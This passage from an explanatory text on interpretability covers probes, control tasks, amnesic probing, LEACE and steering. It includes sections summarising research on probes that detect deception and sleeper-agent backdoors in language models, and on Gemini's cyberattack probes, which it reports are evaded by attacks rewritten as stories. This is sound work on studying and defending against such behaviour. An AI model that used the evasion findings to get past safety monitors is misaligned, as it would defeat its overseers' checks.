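|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) |

A linear probe can read light with 100% accuracy by checking whether h2 is above 0.5, even though the output does not depend on h2. Another can read "smoke or heat" with 100% accuracy by checking whether h1 is below 0.5.

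A probe for smoke alone can be at most 75% accurate. When h1 is 1, there is no smoke. When h1 is 0, smoke is present in four of the six inputs, so the best guess is "smoke", which is wrong for the two inputs with heat only. A more powerful probe would do no better, because those two inputs produce the same activations as inputs with smoke.

Activations can also contain properties that a linear probe cannot read. One example is whether the light sensor agrees with the alarm, meaning that both are on or both are off. They agree for the activation patterns (0, 1) and (1, 0) and disagree for (0, 0) and (1, 1). On a graph, each pair sits at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates one pair from the other. The best linear probe gets seven of the eight inputs right, or 87.5%, while a probe with a hidden layer can get all eight.

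### What an accuracy figure means

An accuracy of 75% for smoke is 25 points better than guessing, since smoke is present in half of the inputs. For "smoke or heat", 75% would be no better than always answering "yes". Researchers therefore compare a probe with a majority baseline, which always predicts the most common label.

A stricter comparison uses a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit classifier reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers scramble the input but preserve much of its information, and some of the scrambled combinations happen to be useful to a linear classifier. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) makes a similar comparison between ELMo, an early language model, and a version with every layer above the word embeddings randomised. Probes identified parts of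 speech with 97.8% accuracy in the trained model and 95.7% in the randomised one. Most of the accuracy in the trained model therefore doesn't depend on anything those upper layers learned.

A high accuracy can also come from the probe's own training. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 used for real parts of speech. "Dog" might get tag 17 and "ran" tag 3, in every sentence where they occur. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag of each word. The probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones is its *selectivity*. The results for ELMo's first layer above the embeddings were:

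| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real grammar but 21.6 points better at memorising. In a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate on the real structure and 93.0% accurate on an arbitrary one. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most common way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

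Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict it from the word's identity alone.

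This explanation points to a weakness in the control task. A random tag depends only on the word, and a language model's activations usually contain the word's identity, so a probe's accuracy on random tags depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its probe, which prompts the language model, had 74.48% accuracy on random tags. This made it look less selective than other probes, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to design such a control for properties of whole sentences, because sentences rarely repeat.

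### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both measured in bits. For smoke in the alarm, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. It falls to 0 when h1 is 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and to 0.92 bits when h1 is 0. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits, so the hidden layer holds 0.31 bits of information about smoke. It holds a full bit about whether light agrees with the alarm, and a linear probe would underestimate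 that amount. An imperfect probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the best probe gives the closest estimate.

Pimentel and colleagues use the same theory to question whether probing is worthwhile. BERT, the language model they studied, almost certainly gives different activations to every sentence, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the plain text does. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct. The interesting question is then how easy the information is to extract, and they acknowledge that this needs a formal definition.

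Their experiments also suggest that parts of speech are a poor test of what a model has learned about context. They compared BERT with embeddings that represent each word without its sentence, and estimated that BERT contained more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, their estimates were higher for BERT in every language, but by at most 12%.

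Voita and Titov offer one way to measure ease of extraction. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99. But Alice must also send the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits than a simple one. The *description length* is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and the probe.

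One version of the calculation counts the cost of the probe's weights directly. Another sends the labels in growing blocks and retrains the probe after each, so that a property costs less if the probe can learn it from a few examples. The two versions gave similar results. For ELMo's first layer, the direct calculation gave:

| Labels | Accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Real parts of speech | 97.5% | 85 kilobits |
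| Random tags | 91.9% | 470 kilobits |

The accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags had the longer description (267 kilobits against 163). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer, and eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter description in all ten.

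Description length separates trained from random networks less sharply. For parts of speech, it was 209 kilobits in trained ELMo and 273 in the randomised version. On one task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer of the trained model had a slightly longer description than the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), although the block-by-block version of the measure reversed this order.

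A powerful probe suits an auditor who wants to know whether someone could recover a private detail from the activations by any means. To find out which information the network represents in an easily usable form, a researcher should use a simple probe or measure description length. Barez and colleagues recommend the least complex probe unless there is a good reason to use another, and ask researchers to report control tasks, results for every layer, and variation between training runs.

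### The Othello network

A simple probe can miss something that a network represents in a simple form if the researcher chooses the wrong labels. This happened with a network trained on Othello, a board game in which one player places black discs, the other places white discs, and each captures lines of the opponent's discs by enclosing them.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3", and the network learned to predict a legal next move. It was given neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy, trained on games that began with just three of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

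Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reached an error of 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. They concluded that the trained network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they used "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The table shows the best accuracy at any layer of the same network:

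| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common label for each square and turn) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. This has the same form as the question of whether light agrees with the alarm, so a linear probe can't compute the answer even when both facts are easy to read separately. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

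Both groups also tested the probes with an *intervention*, which changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. For board positions that can't arise in a legal game, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

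For the linear probe, Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction for the new label to the activations at each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The number α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The directions therefore affect the network's moves as their labels suggest, which probe accuracy alone couldn't have shown. But they may not be the only basis for its predictions, because late in the game the correct moves can often be read at an earlier layer than the complete board.

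The finding extends beyond this one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that interventions with linear probes work about as well in a network with four layers and one attention head per layer as in the original, which has eight layers with eight heads each. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained models from seven families, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and reports further evidence that they learn the board.

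The failure on "black or white" shows why low accuracy is weak evidence that information is absent. In the alarm, we could prove that some information about smoke was missing, because different inputs gave identical activations. In a large network, a probe may fail because it has the wrong form, the wrong labels or too little training data. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) trained a probe to test whether a language model's activations, recorded before it chose an action, represented the path it would not take. The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs of cases, well below the 0.195 scored by a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion treats this as a failure of one probe on one set of tasks and draws no conclusion about whether the model represents such paths.

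### Truth and deception in large language models

Recent work often uses probes to detect properties that matter to safety. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Truthfulness was an early target for probes. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true (described in Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*). Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail on statements containing "not". A probe that detects truth should give opposite answers for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". One that doesn't has probably learned something that was only correlated with truth in its training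 examples.

Deception probes have a similar problem with new data. Bajwa and Poesio trained theirs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 306 true facts. In one version of each example, the instructions described the assistant as honest, and in the other as deceptive. The assistant's reply was the same in both, a fact with its last five words cut off ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), and the probe saw only the activations for the reply. They built similar probes for high-stakes requests, such as a question about a dam that may fail, and for sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim. The table gives the best AUROC among five probe designs:

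| Property | Held-out examples like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The deception probe did well on new scenarios built like its training data, where the honest and deceptive replies had identical wording and only the instructions differed. It did much worse when a character with a reason to lie gave either an honest or a deceptive answer to the same question, so it may have learned to detect instructions to deceive more than deception itself. Model size probably matters too, since a similar probe by Apollo Research on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.964 on the harder dataset. The sycophancy figures are also uncertain, because Bajwa and Poesio didn't test how well the probes separate agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one.

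*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, which is an upper limit because the probes were chosen using the test results. The paper advises organisations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and train probes for those.

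A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information in the work of AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of Gemini agents at work. The result shows that one model's activations can help detect falsification by another, but not what could be decoded from the activations of the agents that falsified the information.

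Probes have done better at detecting *sleeper agents*, models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who recorded activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". They used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction, and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The AUROC for detecting triggered behaviour was over 99%, although the examples used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this result to an unusually large difference between triggered and normal activations, which would show up along many directions. The activations of a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not differ so clearly.

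### Harmful requests

Some probes are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. A probe adds little to the cost of running the model because the model computes the activations anyway. Having a second language model read every request could double that cost.

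Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on several kinds of new data, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal. For example, if the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is still almost exactly −1.

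The design they selected instead takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Taking a maximum risks flagging harmless prompts, because a longer prompt has more scores that could be high. One design that used the single highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

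Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, then in a million requests the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest trusting the probe when its score is very high or very low and passing the uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

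The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both still miss deliberately disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as parts of a story, the probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%.

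## Information a network holds and information it uses

It is tempting to conclude from a successful probe that the network relies on the property. The three-input network shows why this doesn't follow. Take again the past data in which light always equals smoke:

| Smoke, heat, light | h1 | h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

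When light was independent of smoke, no probe for smoke could exceed 75%. Now a probe can read smoke from h2 with 100% accuracy, but the alarm responds to smoke through h1. Setting h2 to 0 changes no score, though a probe retrained afterwards falls back to 75% because only h1 is left to read. Setting h1 to 0 instead makes the alarm sound on every record, while the probe stays at 100%.

Researchers also call a decodable property *encoded*. The network *uses* a property only if the property affects what the network does.

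### Encoding without need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help with their task. Their networks, which were simpler than today's language models, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. Two other versions had only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which these properties varied. They then probed all the networks on new sentences, where guessing would give 50%. One of the networks gave these results:

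| Property | Probe accuracy if it varied in training | Probe accuracy if it was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When the same network started with random embeddings, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and again accuracy was similar whether or not tense had varied in training.

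Training rewards correct outputs and often does little to make a network discard other information. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. The probe's accuracy was lower in networks with smaller representations, although those networks did the task equally well.

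Language models also encode information that doesn't help to predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to the gradients that train the model. For the activations at any one position in a text, they divide the training signal into three parts:

- *Direct learning* improves the prediction of the very next token.
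- *Pre-caching* improves predictions further on, because attention layers at later positions can draw on the activations at this one.
- *Circuit sharing* occurs because the model applies the same weights at every position. Weights that learn to compute something where it is useful also compute it where it isn't.

They tested this account on a network trained on Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes read these squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance. For these squares, direct learning had an influence indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive influence.

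Pre-cached information affects the output only at later tokens, so an experimenter who removes it and checks just the next token could wrongly conclude that the model never uses it. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching made predictions clearly worse but hardly changed how well probes could read grammar. The models therefore seem to learn simple grammar mainly to predict the next token.

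A model can also fail to use information it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials where the model chose a wrong answer. In one setting, the probe found the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove the property from its activations and see whether the network gets worse at its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words. The method has five steps:

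1. Train a linear probe for the property on the activations of one layer.
2. Remove the directions the probe relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, new activations = old activations − (w · old activations) × w.
3. Train another probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common label.
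4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its accuracy at predicting words.
5. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions, since any large change may damage a network.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

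| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
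| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than grammatical relations, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the number of directions removed also varied greatly between them, so Elazar and colleagues don't rank the properties by importance. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case removing them from the last layer would be too late to have an effect.

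In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words, as it did in training. Removing information about the broad part of speech reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Where the right word was "and" or "of", BERT now sometimes predicted words like "rotate" or "say". We would expect these errors from a model that has lost information about what kind of word belongs in a gap.

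### Removing too much or too little

In the alarm example, removal can take out too little or too much. Setting h2 to 0 removes too little, because h1 still carries some information about smoke. Someone who saw that the scores hadn't changed might wrongly conclude that the alarm ignores smoke. In a second round, a probe on h1 would still be 75% accurate, so INLP would remove h1 as well. This erases the whole layer, including everything about heat. Removing two random directions would also erase the whole layer, so the control could not show whether smoke mattered.

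Something similar happened with BERT, whose activations have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two more precise methods. *Mean projection* takes the difference between the average activations for one label and for all the others, and removes that direction. It does this once for each label. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change that gives every label the same average activations. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, with the result for random removal in brackets:

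| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, while the two newer methods removed 12 to 45. For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used those two. With both newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than random removal. BERT did use this grammatical information, but the original figures greatly exaggerated the effect of losing it. The comparison relies on single runs, and it leaves out phrase boundaries because the original data for them was unavailable.

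LEACE also comes with a guarantee. The average output of a linear formula over a group is the same as its output for the group's average activations. If all groups have the same average, the formula therefore can't separate them on average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are exactly what is needed to stop every linear predictor from doing better than a constant guess, as judged by the error measures commonly used in training. For a yes/no property, the edit is

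new activations = old activations − s × d

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and s is a scaled linear estimate of how far the example is above or below average on the property. For smoke in the alarm, d is (−0.5, 1) and s is h2 − 0.5:

| Smoke, heat, light | (h1, h2) before | (h1, h2) after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
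| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.5) | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 |

The average is now (0.25, 0.5) both with and without smoke. The scores have changed, which correctly indicates that the alarm uses smoke. But h1 is 0.25 whenever there is smoke and never otherwise, so a nonlinear probe can still detect smoke every time.

Later layers are nonlinear, so they may recover information that a linear method has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. One remedy is to apply LEACE at every layer in turn. In LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left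 it at 0.69. An older, less precise method raised it to 3.24, so a study using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### Steering along a probe's direction

*Steering* is an intervention that adds a direction to a network's activations to change what the network does, as in the Othello experiment. Using a probe's direction worked there, but it doesn't work for smoke in the alarm.

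At the input (0, 0, 0), the hidden layer is (1, 0) and the score is 0. The best linear probe for smoke uses only h2, because heat also affects h1 and makes it a less reliable sign of smoke. The probe's direction is therefore (0, 1), and adding any amount of it to the hidden layer leaves the score at 0. Adding the difference between the averages, (−0.5, 1), changes the layer to (0.5, 1) and raises the score to 0.5. How reliably a direction indicates smoke doesn't determine how much it influences the output.

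Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and increasing λ reduces the effect of that variation. With λ = 0.01, the alarm's direction is proportional to about (−0.04, 1), close to the best probe's direction. With a very large λ, it is proportional to d.

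Sadeghi and Becker found that, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was never the best one for steering. They compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the direction d did. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well, largely because the probing and steering texts were different.

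Steering with the difference between averages can also fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it about invented places, for example the capital of "Norlandia". A probe distinguished invented names from real ones perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, but steering with the difference between averages made the model invent more answers. They suggest that this direction mostly captured differences in how the prompts were built. The result depends on the behaviour, since in the same model a single direction could both detect and remove unwanted formatting marks around the output. They also found that the angle between the detecting and steering directions doesn't predict whether steering will work.

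In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe that does affect behaviour. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of components and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top components ranked highly on both lists. Removing these shared components changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for components important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. When they ranked the components on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The changed answers weren't more truthful, since most went from "True" to "False".

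### Claims that need an intervention

Claims about what information a model uses need support from an intervention. Examples are the claims that a model refuses a request *because* it represents the request as harmful, or that erasing gender information from the model would make its decisions fairer. By contrast, a detector of harmful requests only has to be accurate on new requests, even if the model doesn't use the information that the detector reads.

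The same is true of an audit that asks whether someone could recover private information from activations. A successful probe proves that they could, but a failed one proves much less, particularly after erasure, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper considers a hospital that shares an image model's activations instead of the X-rays, so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The activations may also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. In the paper's data, 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

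LEACE gives X-rays with and without tubes the same average activations, so any linear diagnosis score must also have the same average in both groups. Suppose a collapsed lung adds 1 to that score whether or not there is a tube. The disease then adds an average of 0.88 to the scores of X-rays with tubes and 0.11 to the scores of those without. To cancel this difference, an X-ray with a tube must score 0.77 lower on average than one with the same diagnosis and no tube. This makes the diagnosis less accurate, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the gap to detect the tube.

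In the hospital data, tubes were still detectable from the erased activations among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor might miss this and pass the network, because an attacker with only those activations was worse at identifying tubes than someone guessing from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues instead equalise the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, which restored most of the accuracy that linear diagnosis had lost. The diagnosis is still strong evidence about the tube, and the guarantee still covers only linear probes, so an auditor also needs to try nonlinear ones within each diagnosis group.

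## Attributions and probes applied to the same model

Attributions and probes can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. For the three-input alarm at (1, 1, 1), Shapley values assign half of the credit to smoke and none to light, while a probe predicts light from the hidden layer with 100% accuracy and smoke with only 75%. Both results are correct because Shapley values measure how much each input contributes to the output, while probe accuracy measures how well each input can be predicted from the hidden layer.

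The table compares the four tools. Its last row gives the attributions for smoke, heat and light at (1, 1, 1), and the best probe accuracies when all eight on/off inputs are equally likely.

| | Saliency map | LIME | Shapley values | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How strongly does the score respond to a very small change in each feature? | Which simple formula imitates the network near this input? | How much of the change from the baseline score belongs to each feature? | Can a classifier predict this property from the activations? |
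| One prediction or many | One | One | One, though users often average over many | Many |
| Access needed | Weights | Outputs for altered inputs | Outputs for altered inputs | Activations |
| Labels needed | No | No | No | Yes, for the property |
| Anything trained | No | A surrogate for each prediction | Usually no, but KernelSHAP fits a regression | The probe |
| Most influential choice | The output to explain, and any baseline | The width of the neighbourhood | How to fill in absent features | The labels and the type of probe |
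| Typical wrong conclusion | "The dark pixels played no part" | "The model follows this formula everywhere" | "Without this feature, the score would fall by its value" | "The network uses this property" |
| Result for the alarm | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0), or (0.2, 0.2, 0) with a narrower kernel | (1/2, 1/2, 0) with a baseline of zero | Smoke 75%, heat 75%, light 100% |

A probe can fully decode light, which the network does not use, but only partly decode smoke, which it does use. Using an input can make it harder to decode, because a network that combines two inputs, as h1 does with smoke and heat, may keep only the combination.

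The two kinds of tool can also complement each other. Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2, 0) both for this alarm and for the one that needs smoke and heat together, but a probe for "smoke or heat" distinguishes the two. It is 100% accurate on the first alarm's hidden layer. If the second alarm computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) in a hidden unit, the same probe is only 75% accurate there, no better than always answering "yes".

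### What each tool estimates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state exactly what quantity a method estimates before drawing conclusions from it. They say that saliency maps and LIME estimate sensitivity near one input, Shapley values estimate contributions relative to a chosen baseline, and linear probes estimate only whether a property is decodable.

They sort the evidence for such claims by Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which has three rungs:

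- *Association*: does A tend to occur with B?
- *Intervention*: does changing A change B?
- *Counterfactual*: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence from one rung of the ladder of causation (association, intervention, counterfactual) doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Suppose a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request. This is an association, and it would also arise if an earlier part of the model affected both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations and observing more refusals is an intervention. A counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying.

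Joshi and colleagues place both probes and attributions on the lowest rung. This seems too strict for LIME and Shapley values. Both tools run the network on changed inputs, so each run is a small intervention, and the same paper puts changes to a prompt on the second rung. But both tools make only the changes that their baseline or masks prescribe, then merge the results into one number per feature. The merged numbers don't support claims about those particular changes, although the individual runs would.

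If a network always gives the same output for the same input, rerunning it with one input changed also answers the counterfactual question. For example, the alarm at (1, 1, 1) would still have sounded without smoke. Claims about concepts inside a language model are harder to establish because a change to the activations may alter several concepts at once. Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed.

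They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals with the evidence behind them. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could imply a higher rung than the method reached, for instance when a paper used "encodes" for a probing result. Leaving out claims that rested only on conventional phrasing lowered the figure to 47%. Language models classified the claims, and agreement among seven of them was moderate, at 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

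### Sentiment in GPT-2

Researchers can test attributions inside a language model by changing many internal parts one at a time and comparing the measured effects with the attributions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using one-sentence film reviews and GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters.

The features they scored were not words but the output of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

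activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is an SAE feature, and f is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. For "a wonderful film", one active feature might respond to praise and another to cinema. Researchers use SAEs hoping that each feature has a single recognisable meaning, which individual units often lack. The dictionary here had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2.

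Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes to predict from these strengths whether a review was positive. A linear probe was 76.1% accurate and a small nonlinear one 73.5%. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to divide each probe's output among the SAE features, and averaged the results over 2,000 reviews. To measure the features' effects, they raised one feature at a time at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The comparison covered 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews.

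For the nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods agreed moderately to strongly on which features were important, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. Asterisks in the table mark correlations that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Ranking of the features | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
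|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Nonlinear | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Nonlinear | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

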